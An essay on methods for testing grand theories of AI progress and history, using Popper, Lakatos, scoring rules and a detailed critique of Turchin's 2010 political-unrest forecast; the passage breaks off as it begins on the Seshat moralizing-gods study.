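# How to test grand structural theories of AI's trajectory against evidence

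## What counts as a fair test of a large theory

A structural theory explains the broad course of events mainly by slow, large-scale forces rather than by individual decisions or accidents. Historians have produced many, such as the demographic-structural theory, in which population growth outruns the food supply, increases the number of people competing for elite positions and drains the treasury until the state breaks down. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) reason similarly. In one influential view, progress depends mainly on how much computation developers use to train their systems, so anyone who can project the growth of chips and budgets can estimate when machines will match people.

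Governments and companies already plan around large theories of AI's trajectory. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the forecasting methods behind such plans immature and complain that hardly anyone has independently checked the influential models. These models are hard to check, for reasons that have little to do with computers.

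### Why the evidence is thin

Human history has run only once, which makes large theories about its course hard to test. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that someone who had watched only one caterpillar grow, however carefully, would have no grounds for expecting it to become a butterfly. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the passage.

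A theorist can try to get round this by dividing history into periods and treating each as a case. In *Toward Cliodynamics*, Turchin (2011) compared seven long cycles of population growth and decline in England, France, Rome and Russia. Unrest averaged 0.6 events per decade during growth and 3.8 during decline, and the decline was the more violent phase in all seven cycles. The pattern is strong, but seven cycles from four societies fall well short of seven independent experiments. Turchin dates the start of both the English and the French decline to 1316, for example, and both declines include the Black Death and the Hundred Years' War.

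Those cycles lasted between 150 and about 330 years each, so a theorist would not live long enough to check a prediction about the next full one. AI theories cover shorter periods, but the outcome that most of them concern has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues make this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Nobody has a track record in predicting AGI, because it has not arrived.

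A fair test also depends on how its terms are defined. In one large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 and expected the full automation of labour by 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since employers have to adopt machines after engineers build them, but question wording alone can move answers by ten to fifteen years. Definitions also differ for "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time between human-level and superintelligent machines, and calls it fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. If laboratories made very rapid gains and released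 nothing for a while, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but would not yet have begun by Christiano's.

The usual remedy is an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands for something the theory is about, such as riots per year for "instability" or a test score for "ability". Some indicators become less useful over time. When MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and so many models have since scored in the high 80s that the test barely separates them. Other indicators measure something other than what was intended. The historian Bret Devereaux objected that a well-known chart of deaths in war across the centuries really shows how much evidence of battles has survived. Turchin agreed about the chart, but not that the data are useless. He thinks the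 analyst has to model the measuring process along with the thing measured.

### Popper's objection

Popper thought the problem was more basic than scarce data. He criticized historicism, the belief that history necessarily moves towards a fixed end under its own laws, and he mainly had Marx in mind.

Popper's first argument distinguishes conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Natural scientists mostly make conditional predictions. They can prophesy an eclipse only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and neither is true of a modern society. Historicists also mistake trends for laws. A law holds wherever its conditions hold, whereas a trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produced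 it. Popper's example was the accumulation of factories and machinery, which Marx treated as a general tendency but which nobody should expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper recommended continually trying to imagine the conditions under which one's favourite trend would disappear.

Writers on technology have often neglected that discipline. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the habit back to the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and turned this into a "Law of Acceleration". He extended the law to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil does something similar with computer chips. He concedes that each technology levels off, but argues that each new one starts a steeper curve, so the total grows exponentially.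 He applies this "Law of Accelerating Returns" to everything from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. The physicist Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, prefers S-shaped curves that flatten out. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it now stands at about 92%. Modis had called his figure notional, but he too had relied on the shape of a curve to predict when growth would end.

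Popper's second argument is more ambitious. According to McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, its first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and its second is that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods. Popper concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, that there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails. The argument depends on the second premise, which holds because if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from trends in population and resources but could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food.

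This applies more directly to AI than to almost any other subject, because AI progress is largely the growth of knowledge. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* uses Popper to argue against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and concludes that such forecasts are impossible in principle.

That conclusion seems too strong. Popper is right that nobody can write down next year's algorithm now, but most AI theories concern rates and dates, and people sometimes forecast a rate without knowing the discoveries behind it. For decades chipmakers projected a steady doubling of the components on a chip, and kept to it with techniques that no one could have described at the start. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who predicted a technological "singularity" in 1983, relied on this distinction. According to Fisher and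 Severini, he thought the event more certain than the process that would bring it about, and called the process unimportant. But Malthus was also forecasting a quantity, and his forecast failed because he did not know what would be discovered. Whether a rate of discovery can be projected therefore has to be settled case by case, and any such projection relies on a trend in Popper's sense, whose conditions need to be stated. The difficulty is worst where a theory has AI speeding up AI research, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might move beyond human level, also identifies such loops as the hardest place to make reliable forecasts.

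McDonough adds that people can respond to a theory in ways it did not allow for. Once Marx had published, for example, capitalists could read him, learn where their system was weak and change their practices, so his book became new knowledge that his theory had not accounted for. Forecasts about AI also have readers with money and power. A forecast that frightens a government into regulation, or excites investors into building more data centres, changes the conditions it assumed.

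### Prediction as a test

Turchin's 2011 article replies to people, above all Popper, who think a science of history is impossible. He grants most of what Popper says about forecasting the future, and adds the problems of self-defeating prophecies and mathematical chaos, in which tiny errors in measuring the present grow until they swamp the forecast. But he denies that science depends on forecasting the future. Physicists understand the laws behind the weather well, yet they cannot forecast it more than seven to ten days ahead.

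In Turchin's account, scientists need predictions to test theories. A forecaster assumes that a theory is true and uses it to predict what will happen. A tester derives a consequence from the theory, compares it with what happened, and judges how far the match supports the theory, preferably against a rival theory with a different consequence. The event can be in the past, as long as the theorist did not know about it. Turchin calls a prediction about the past a retrodiction. His ideal test is out-of-sample, meaning that it uses data that played no part in building or tuning the theory.

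Turchin's best example is the spread of Christianity. The sociologist Rodney Stark had guessed that there were about a thousand Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade, which gives a little over six million by the year 300. He learned only some years later, through a colleague, that the historian Roger Bagnall had reconstructed conversion in Egypt from papyri, and that the result agreed with his curve. Turchin then took a model in which converts make further converts, fitted it to the Egyptian figures from before 300, and used it to predict the share of Christians in a list of Roman office-holders from after 330. The model accounted for 57% of the variation in the new data.

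This is a real test because Turchin could have failed it, but it is a fairly easy one. Both series rise, so many rising curves would have fit reasonably well. Turchin had rejected two rival models because of the shape of their curves on data about conversion to Islam, but his article doesn't report how well they fit the office-holder data, even though by his own standard the comparison between theories is what counts.

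His answer to Popper works partly because, as the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out, Popper's preface expressly allows people to test social theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. So the two men disagree less about testing than about how much a theory can cover. Popper allows a theorist to derive "if population presses on resources, unrest will rise" and check it against evidence, but a theorist who predicts the date of a revolution, or of AGI, has to defend every condition on which the date depends.

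Turchin points out a weakness of retrodiction in a later blog post. Logically, it shouldn't matter whether data are old or new, but known facts "contaminate" a theory while its author is building it, so testing the theory on them is circular. The crude form of this is post hoc fitting, in which someone adjusts the theory, its indicators or the way of grading it after seeing the outcome, and the theory then appears to have succeeded. People do this in good faith. When there are a dozen plausible measures of "instability", it is natural to feel that the one that rose was the right one all along.

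Turchin proposes testing a theory against historical facts the theorist has not seen, gathered from specialists who know them, and publishing the predictions before the analysis. Publishing them first is a form of pre-registration, which means publicly recording, before anyone sees the results, what the theory predicts, which indicator will measure it, by when, and how the prediction will be graded. He notes that surprisingly few scientists do this. He had done it as an ecologist, and in 2010 he published a forecast of political unrest. Anyone proposing a theory about AI has little excuse not to pre-register it, because the outcomes arrive within years.

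### Putting a number on success

Suppose a theorist gives a heavily indebted state an 80% chance of defaulting within ten years, and the state does default. Suppose also that 30% of comparable states default in any ten-year span. That 30% is the base rate, or how often the outcome happens whether or not the theory is true.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The theorist scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a forecaster who knew only the base rate scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark.

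The likelihood ratio measures how much the event should change a reader's opinion of the theory. It divides the probability of the result under the theory by its probability under a rival, here the base rate, which gives 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. The reader multiplies their previous odds by that ratio. Someone who gave the theory an even chance should now give it about 73%. Someone who gave it 10% should move only to about 23%, and would need four such successes, each independent of the others, to reach 85%. Had the state not defaulted, the theorist would have scored 0.64 against 0.09 for the base rate, and the odds would have moved by 3.5 to 1 against the theory, so in this example a bold prediction's failure would have shifted the odds more than its success did.

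This result depends on the assumption that 30% of comparable states default. If critics show that the share is 70%, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, and the same correct prediction is almost no evidence for the theory. Much of any dispute over a theory's record is therefore about which cases are comparable. Some events, such as the arrival of AGI, have no comparison class, so the only sensible benchmark is the probability that a rival theory gave.

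A theorist who instead says that a default is "likely at some point" can choose after the event whether "likely" meant 55%, which would score 0.20 if the default came, or 95%, which would score 0.0025. There is also no date by which the absence of a default would count as a miss. Even a default would be poor evidence for the theory. If the risk is 30% each decade, independent of the last, the chance of at least one default in a century is 97%. A person with no theory would also have expected one, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 1.03.

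### Repairing a theory after a miss

Few theorists abandon a theory after one failure, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that they shouldn't. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it did not properly explain the moon's motion. Newtonians rightly kept the theory and worked on the discrepancies. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos therefore proposed judging a whole research programme, which has a "hard core" that its supporters will not give up and a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions that they adjust when facts contradict the theory.

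An adjustment to a theory is good only if it leads to new predictions. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a change theoretically progressive if the new version predicts some novel fact, one that the old version made improbable or ruled out. The change is empirically progressive if some of those predictions then come true. A change that fails either condition is degenerating. Like Turchin, Lakatos counted predictions about the past, so long as they were new.

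Lakatos contrasted Newton's theory with Marxism. Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did, after his death. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia, they explained it afterwards, just as they explained workers' rising living standards with a theory of imperialism. Lakatos accepted that the early Marxist predictions were bold, but objected that every later assumption served only to explain facts already known.

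The distinction is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a theory predicts that AI systems will do most software work by a certain year, and they don't. One defender blames a shortage of electricity and predicts that over the next two years developers with spare power will pull ahead of equally rich developers without it. This repair is progressive, at least in the theoretical sense, because the new prediction could turn out false. Another defender replies that the change did happen, but inside the laboratories, where outsiders can't see it. This might be true. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative records of what AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the companies. But unless this defender names something an outsider could check, the reply protects the theory without adding to it.

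Lakatos allowed that a young programme may need decades before it predicts anything surprising, and he saw nothing dishonest in sticking with a degenerating one and trying to turn it round. He asked only that its supporters "keep the record public". A theorist who moves a predicted date from 2027 to 2030 may have good reasons, and the new prediction should be scored separately when 2030 comes, but the miss in 2027 still counts.

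## Turchin's 2010 forecast of political unrest

At the start of 2010, the journal *Nature* invited scientists and policymakers to say where their fields would be in ten years. Turchin, then an ecologist at the University of Connecticut, replied in a short letter that western Europe and the United States were likely to see "growing instability" over the next decade. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) compared this forecast with counts of riots and demonstrations and judged it accurate. Andrey Korotayev is a Russian specialist in the structural-demographic theory behind the forecast. Their paper appeared in the summer of 2020, during the protests in American cities over the police killing of George Floyd, and the press was soon calling Turchin a seer.

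Turchin's 2010 forecast of political unrest is probably the best-known forecast from any structural theory of history. The formulas, data and code have also been published, so outsiders can examine how demanding the test was.

### The theory

Turchin calls his field cliodynamics. Its practitioners build mathematical models of how societies change and compare them with large historical datasets. The historian Bret Devereaux, a sceptic, describes the promise of such work in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021) as finding clear rules in the noise of history.

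The letter drew on the demographic-structural theory, which Turchin now usually calls structural-demographic. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed it in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, explains how it works in a farming society. When population grows faster than the yield of the land, prices rise, real wages fall and poor people move to the towns. Cheap labour enriches employers, so more families want high office, but the number of offices hardly grows. Turchin calls this elite overproduction, and in his studies of older societies it predicted state collapse more reliably than anything else. Meanwhile the state pays for a larger army and bureaucracy at rising prices until it runs out of money. Civil war then shrinks both the population and the elite, and the cycle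 starts again.

Population growth is unlikely to starve modern Americans, so Turchin restated the theory in terms of the labour market. In his theory, when more people want work than employers need, wages grow more slowly than the economy and the difference goes to the elite. In the United States, the labour supply began growing faster in the late 1960s, as the Baby Boomers came of age and a new law admitted more immigrants, and demand for labour stopped growing around 2000. In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, Turchin (2013) fitted an equation to American real wages since 1927. GDP per head alone accounted for 73% of the variation. Adding the balance of labour supply and demand, and the minimum wage as a stand-in for political attitudes, raised this to 98%. Turchin chose a five-year delay to match when wage growth ended, but the equation also reproduced smaller ups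 and downs in later decades, which he had not tuned it to do. This is decent evidence for his explanation of wages, but it doesn't yet show that wages affect rioting.

Turchin borrows Goldstone's comparison of political unrest to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly and analysts can measure it, but nobody can foresee the trigger, such as the Tunisian fruit vendor who set himself on fire and began the Arab Spring. Turchin therefore forecasts only the pressure. Such a theory fails only if pressure rises for years and no unrest follows, so any test of it depends on how much unrest counts and how many years must pass.

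### The Political Stress Indicator

Goldstone combined the pressures into one number, the Political Stress Indicator, usually written Ψ, and Turchin revised the formula. It multiplies three factors, one each for the population, the elite and the state:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is mass mobilization potential, the readiness of ordinary people to protest:

MMP = (1/w) × (urban share of the population) × (share of the population aged 20 to 29)

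Here w is the relative wage, a worker's wage divided by GDP per head. If GDP per head grows and wages don't, w falls and 1/w rises. The formula includes the other two terms because people in cities can organise more easily than scattered villagers, and people in their twenties are the easiest to radicalise.

EMP is elite mobilization potential, the intensity of competition at the top:

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

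In this formula, ε is average elite income relative to GDP per head, so 1/ε rises as elites' relative income falls. E is the number of elites, N is the total population and s is the number of government employees per person, so E/(sN) is the number of elites per government job.

SFD is state fiscal distress:

SFD = (Y/G) × (1 − T)

Y/G is the national debt divided by GDP, and T is the share of people who trust the government. The US index begins in 1958 because its measure of distrust comes from a Pew Research Center poll that started that year.

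Most of the other terms also come from public statistics, but Turchin did not count the elite. He calculated its size from wages, on the assumption that the elite share of the population, e, grows when the relative wage is below some level w₀ and shrinks when it is above:

de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

where μ₀ sets the speed of the response. He then assumed that elites divide whatever output is left after workers have their wages, which gives ε = (1 − λw)/e, with λ the share of the population that works. Putting this into the formula for EMP gives e²/(s(1 − λw)). Elite numbers therefore enter squared, and a rise of 41% in e is enough to double the factor if nothing else changes. The wage series also drives two of the three factors. When Turchin and Korotayev report that immiseration and elite competition both rose, much of the agreement comes from the arithmetic.

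Turchin has also measured elite overproduction by the largest fortunes relative to median income, the cost of an elite education, and polarization in Congress, according to the project page for his *Age of Discord II*. *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025) used present-day data for the elite part of the index instead of simulating it.

Multiplying the factors makes the index sensitive to trends that coincide. If all three factors rise by 26%, the index roughly doubles, while an average of the three would rise by only 26%. If one factor doubles, another halves and the third stays the same, the index doesn't change. Only relative changes matter, because multiplying a factor by a constant doesn't change the shape of the index's curve. Turchin used this in his study of the American Civil War. He saw no fiscal crisis in the United States before 1861, so he held the state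 factor constant and multiplied the other two. The resulting index fell gradually to a low around 1830, began to climb after 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s, ahead of the war. The match is impressive, but it shows that a theorist can leave out one of the theory's three factors when a case doesn't need it.

### The 2020 assessment

Turchin and Korotayev measured unrest with two series from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which gives yearly figures for more than 200 countries. The first counts anti-government demonstrations, which are peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people against the government or its policies. The second counts riots, which are violent demonstrations or clashes of more than 100 people. Turchin and Korotayev left out purges, revolutions and major government crises because these are too rare in Western democracies to show a trend.

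The data end in 2018. In the United States, riots and demonstrations both peaked in the late 1960s, then stayed low until 2010. After that, the yearly number of each rose about tenfold, with demonstrations five times as common as riots. In Britain, the earlier peak came in the early 1980s, when riots were about twice as common as demonstrations. British unrest then fell to very low numbers and rose steeply after 2010. As in the United States, most of the new events were peaceful.

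Two facts count in the forecast's favour. First, violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years by 2010, depending on the country, so extrapolating the trend would have given the wrong forecast. In 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker published *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence was in decline. Second, the retrospective analysis was finished in January 2020, so the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd did not affect its result.

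### Weaknesses of the test

The paper has no equation that converts the stress index into a number of riots. It shows that calculated stress and riots both rose, which tests only the direction of the forecast, and it relies on past correlation to link the two. In his 2012 article, Turchin compared political deaths in the United States from 1780 to 2010 with five measures of pressure, such as the share of immigrants and the ratio of the largest fortune to the median wage, and found correlations between 0.44 and 0.68. But the long wave in those data completed only one full cycle, from about 1800 to 1950. Series that each rise and fall once over two centuries will often correlate even if none of them affects the others.

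Predicting the direction of change is also an easy test when unrest starts so low. A return to a middling level would have counted as growth, and part of the tenfold rise comes from dividing by a small number. Turchin and Korotayev write that in every case studied in detail, a peaceful spell of one or two generations gave way to a violent phase. Anyone who believed this, and knew how long the West had been calm, could have made the same forecast without an index. They answer that counting years is exactly the wrong method, because calm periods vary in length and only the pressures show when one will end. That is a reasonable reply, but the 2010 forecast can't test it because both methods would have given the same result.

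The letter named no indicator, so the measures used to test it were chosen in 2020, when the decade was nearly over. In 2012, Turchin had counted only events in which somebody died, excluding peaceful demonstrations and strikes as part of normal democratic life rather than instability. Riots also rose about tenfold, so the verdict does not depend on the demonstrations. But the choice of measure affects how bold the forecast looks. Riots and demonstrations were falling before 2010. Deadly events, according to Turchin's 2012 article, had shown a general upward tendency since the 1950s, driven in the later decades by terrorism and shooting rampages, so by that measure he was predicting that a trend would continue.

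Counts like these depend on what newspapers report and how the compilers read them. The paper checks for this by comparing the archive's American riots with Turchin's own database of 1,590 deadly events. The two agree on the broad pattern, but the comparison stops in 2010, so it can't show whether the archive's counting stayed consistent through the decade the forecast covers.

Only the United States and Britain had their own models, and Korotayev and three colleagues published the British one in 2017, when most of the decade was over. Yet riots and demonstrations also rose in France, Italy and Spain, and Turchin and Korotayev present the remarkable similarity of the five curves after 2010 as further support. The similarity may instead count against the theory, because they also say that each country needs its own model, and the earlier peaks had come at quite different times. A shared cause,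 such as the 2008 financial crisis and the budget cuts that followed, social media, or the example of the Arab Spring, would explain it more simply. The theory could still be right if pressure had risen in step across the West, but nobody had calculated the index for three of the five countries. Turchin and Korotayev grant that the index leaves out world food prices and revolutions abroad. They also grant that such closely connected countries are not independent cases, so the five rises are probably closer to one observation than to five.

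The authors also rest their case on earlier studies, which they list in a table of 21 entries. Nineteen concern a particular crisis, such as the English Civil War or the Russian Revolution, and the other two survey several. One of the nineteen is the contemporary American crisis itself. A list of crises can show that stress was high before each of them, but not how often stress was high without a crisis following. If stress was high before every crisis and also in half of all calm periods, the likelihood ratio from finding high stress would be only 2. If it was high in one calm period in ten, the ratio would be 10. Turchin's work on long cycles partly answers this objection because it covers calm centuries as well as violent ones, but the table gives no count of false alarms.

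In an essay on scientific history, the historian David Bell (2024) notes that Turchin finds the same dangerous pressures in the Chartist Britain of the 1830s as in France before its Wars of Religion, although Britain had no revolution. Turchin attributes this to emigration, flexible governments and new rights for workers. Bell observes that most textbooks give these reasons, and that Turchin has to set aside the mathematics to use them.

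The Arab Spring shows that Turchin's theory can accommodate revolts that follow either falling or rising living standards. In 2012 Turchin called the uprisings an excellent illustration of the theory and listed the growing misery of the poor among the ingredients, though he warned that nobody had yet analysed the events carefully. *A Trap At The Escape From The Trap?* (Korotayev, Zinkina and colleagues, 2011) had found that poverty and inequality in the same countries were relatively low by the standards of poor countries. Life expectancy in Egypt, Libya and Syria had risen from 45–50 years in 1960 to 70–75 by 2010. Food consumption per head had also been rising before every earlier upheaval the paper covered, including the Iranian Revolution of 1979 and the Algerian civil war. Korotayev and his colleagues argue that better food saves children's lives, and that the surviving children become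 a crowd of young adults looking for work in the cities. This fits Turchin's formula, which has terms for youth and for cities. They did go on to publish a forecast of instability in Africa and West Asia for 2012 to 2050, as Lakatos would have asked.

### The other reason to expect trouble around 2020

Turchin had a second reason for his forecast, separate from the index. American political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and continuing the pattern gives another peak around 2020. He suspects a cycle of two generations, in which people who have lived through civil conflict want no more of it and keep the peace while they run the country, but their grandchildren have no such memories. As the sociologist William Davies notes in *Peter Turchin’s empty prophecies* (2023), the letter to *Nature* included this sequence. In 2012 Turchin called the extension to 2020 a simple projection,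 not a scientific prediction.

The evidence for the cycle is thin. The United States had no peak around 1820, and Chinese records do not show the pattern. The economist Robin Hanson said on his blog Overcoming Bias that the three peaks "mildly" raised his expectation of unrest, and noted that Turchin's longer cycle pointed to the decades around 2040.

Turchin and Korotayev gave three reasons for leaving the 50-year cycle out of their 2020 model. They saw value in a simpler model, especially one built on forces that operate in all known states. The 2010 forecast had used that simpler model, and changing it afterwards would contaminate the prediction. And because the cycle was due to peak around 2020, adding it would only have strengthened the forecast. The third reason points to a problem, because if a generational cycle and a build-up of structural pressure both lead one to expect unrest,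 its arrival isn't evidence for one theory over the other. Even the publicity for the 2020 paper, as carried by SciTechDaily, credited the 50-year cycle, which the model left out.

The forecast's date has also shifted. The 2020 paper tests a sentence about the decade from 2010, and its authors insist that the sentence concerned no particular year. In November 2016 Turchin wrote in UConn Today that his model had shown violence peaking in the 2020s, and cited the same letter. In June 2020 an article in *Time* magazine (Chan, 2020) described it as a forecast of unrest in 2020. If the 2010s had stayed quiet, Turchin's defenders could still have pointed to a later period.

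### Was it luck?

Davies thinks Turchin "lucked out", because *Nature* had asked for speculation and by 2010 the United States was already becoming more divided after the financial crisis. He also complains that *End Times*, Turchin's 2023 book, never really explains its model, and that Turchin adds conditions as he goes. In the book, unrest also requires many radicals and an organised population, so Davies wonders whether the theory is circular.

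The charge that Turchin was lucky is only half right. The rise in unrest had already appeared in data ending in 2018, so the events of 2020 cannot explain it. The objection about 2008 is stronger, because that rival explanation was already available when Turchin wrote. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020), he recalls that he began collecting American data around 2006 and had a complete model by early 2010. But he published the details three years later, and the curve in the 2020 paper uses data up to 2011, so it can't be exactly the curve he had when he wrote his 2010 letter. Outsiders have to take his word for what the model showed then. When a Vice journalist asked whether he felt vindicated, Turchin said that the theory had been validated, not he, and that nobody could have been certain.

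Bell's other complaints concern the theory itself. Turchin and a co-author explained the French Wars of Religion at length without discussing religion. They admitted that their figures for medieval France were crude but still drew confident conclusions from them about how a shrinking nobility helped to restore order. These points count more against the historical studies than against the American forecast, for which the data are good. But the authors say that retrodiction is their main way of testing the theory, so poor medieval data weaken its main support.

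### What has happened since 2019

Turchin did once set a threshold in advance. *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, which he wrote in January 2017 after critics pressed him for numbers, uses the measures from his 2012 article. He predicted that by 2025 the United States would have more than 100 deadly political events in five years, and more than five deaths per million people. If it did not, he wrote, the theory "is wrong". The average from 1780 to 2010 was 35 events in five years.

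In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) reports that the latest five-year count "just exceeded 100 events" and takes this as further support for his prediction. He does not mention deaths, for which the prediction set a threshold of five per million. In a country of about 335 million, that means some 1,700 deaths, or about 17 per event if there were a hundred events. Nearly half the events in his database up to 2010 killed exactly one person, so the United States seems very unlikely to have reached that threshold. Turchin warned in 2017 that modern surgeons save many gunshot victims who would once have died, and that one atrocity can distort the death rate. Both are good reasons to prefer counting events, but he still included both thresholds in the prediction.

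The threshold for events was also easier to reach than the average of 35 suggests. A reader commented under the 2017 post that rampage shootings already made up most of the recent entries in the database. He compared the database with *Mother Jones* magazine's list of mass shootings and estimated about 70 rampages for 2011 to 2016, which would put the count more than halfway to 100 before the forecast period began.

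The kind of violence also matters. In 2012 Turchin wrote that the rampages would either fizzle out or, if they reflected deeper pressures, eventually be joined by other forms of political violence, as in every earlier peak. He now finds that individuals, not groups, are behind most of the current events. He has proposed reasons for this, but the pattern differs from the mixture of riots, strikes and terrorism he described for 1920 and 1970. *The Rise of Political Violence in the United States*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives a rival account based on partisan, racial and gender resentment, in which the people readiest to endorse violence were Democrats and Republicans hostile to women.

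Other measures of American unrest disagree with one another. Turchin (2020) reports that in the summer of 2020 demonstrations took place in every state and more than a dozen people died. He told Wood (2020), in *The Next Decade Could Be Even Worse*, that the decade ahead would bring at best the havoc of the late 1960s and at worst civil war. The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) describes rising threats against public officials and a surge in extremist attacks, most of them from the right. Yet in 2025 far-right attacks killed three people and far-left attacks killed one, according to figures from the think tank CSIS in Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades*. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* places the current level of violence far below that of the worst periods in American history, but describes it as similar to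 how those periods began. According to The New Republic (2025), the "No Kings" marches of 14 June 2025 were probably the largest single day of protest in the country's history. They count as evidence of instability under Turchin's 2020 measure but not under his 2012 measure.

The forecast has no agreed score for Europe. According to the press list in Turchin's *Work on Political Instability*, an editorial in the magazine *Le Point* credited Turchin with having understood the causes of violence in Paris in October 2026. The 2010 letter covered western Europe, but it gave no country, date or amount of unrest that would let a reader judge whether riots in Paris sixteen years later count as a success for the forecast.

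### The forecast as it could have been scored

In 2010, Turchin could have used an existing archive to write a version of his forecast that anyone could grade. The table compares that version with what he published. The 80% is one interpretation of "likely".

| | 2010 letter | 2017 post | Scoreable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Instability | Political violence with at least one death | Riots, by the archive's definition |
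| Place | United States and western Europe | United States | United States |
| Threshold | Some growth | Over 100 events and over 5 deaths per million in five years | Yearly average at least double that of 2001–2010 |
| Source | None | Turchin's own database | Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive |
| Date | The next decade | By 2025 | 2011–2020, graded in 2021 |
| Probability | "Likely" | None | 80% |
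| Base rate | None | None | How often riots doubled from one decade to the next |

The base rate needs a careful count from the archive. On Turchin's published curves, the 1960s look like the only American decade from the 1930s to the 2000s that would have passed, which suggests a base rate of about one in eight. The rise to 2018 was so large that the forecast would almost certainly have come true. Its Brier score would then have been 0.04, against 0.77 for a forecaster who knew only the base rate. The likelihood ratio would be 0.8 divided by 0.125, or 6.4, so a reader who began at even odds between Turchin's theory and the base rate should move to about 86% for the theory.

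That figure overstates the support for the theory because it compares the theory only with chance. Someone who believed that financial crises cause unrest might have given the same event a 70% probability in 2010. Compared with that forecast, the likelihood ratio is 1.14, which raises a reader's confidence in the theory from 50% to 53%. Someone who merely counted fifty years from 1970 might also have said 80%, in which case the result is no evidence either way.

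A comparison between countries would help distinguish the theory's predictive success from the effects of a shared shock. Turchin could calculate the index for a dozen Western countries and publish the results with a prediction that riots will rise more in the six where the index has risen most than in the other six. A financial crisis that hit all twelve equally would not help him, and guesswork would be right about half the time. He would also have to specify beforehand how to measure elites, so that nobody could switch proxies after seeing the data. His team has the material for such a test. Turchin and Georg Orlandi published a study of Japan in 2025, and he says his group is now adapting the theory to twelve present-day states and will publish a forecast for each.

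## The moralizing gods study and its missing data

Turchin could test his 2010 forecast of political unrest because an archive had yearly counts of riots. For most of the human past, nobody kept such counts. To test theories over that longer period, Turchin and a large group of historians, archaeologists and anthropologists built Seshat, a databank that turns what specialists know about past societies into numbers and yes-or-no codes. Its most famous result appeared in *Nature* in 2019, but the authors retracted it two years later, after critics found that most of the data for its central variable were missing.

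### Which came first

Many religions have gods who punish people for neglecting a sacrifice or breaking a taboo. Fewer have moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another. Researchers usually extend the term to include impersonal forces such as karma.

According to the Big Gods hypothesis, which the psychologist Ara Norenzayan did much to develop, belief in moralizing gods helped large societies to form. In a village everyone knows who cheats, but in a city of strangers a cheat can enjoy the benefits of cooperation and disappear. People who believe that an all-knowing god is watching may behave honestly even when no human is. Groups with this belief can therefore grow larger, overcome their neighbours and spread the belief. The opposing view is that societies grew large for other reasons and moralizing gods came afterwards.

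Both accounts predict such gods in large societies, and researchers had long found them there, so only the order of events can distinguish the accounts. In earlier studies of Austronesian peoples and Viking-age Scandinavia, the belief came first, while in studies of Eurasian empires, growth came first. Each study covered one part of the world and used crude measures of complexity.

### The 2019 study

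In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with data on 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. Harvey Whitehouse is an anthropologist at Oxford, and Turchin was one of his twelve co-authors. Seshat's designers had picked ten parts of the world and three areas in each: one where complex society arose early, such as Egypt, one where it arose late, such as Iceland, and one in between. For each area, the team recorded whichever society held it at AD 100, AD 200 and so on, as far back as the scholarship allowed.

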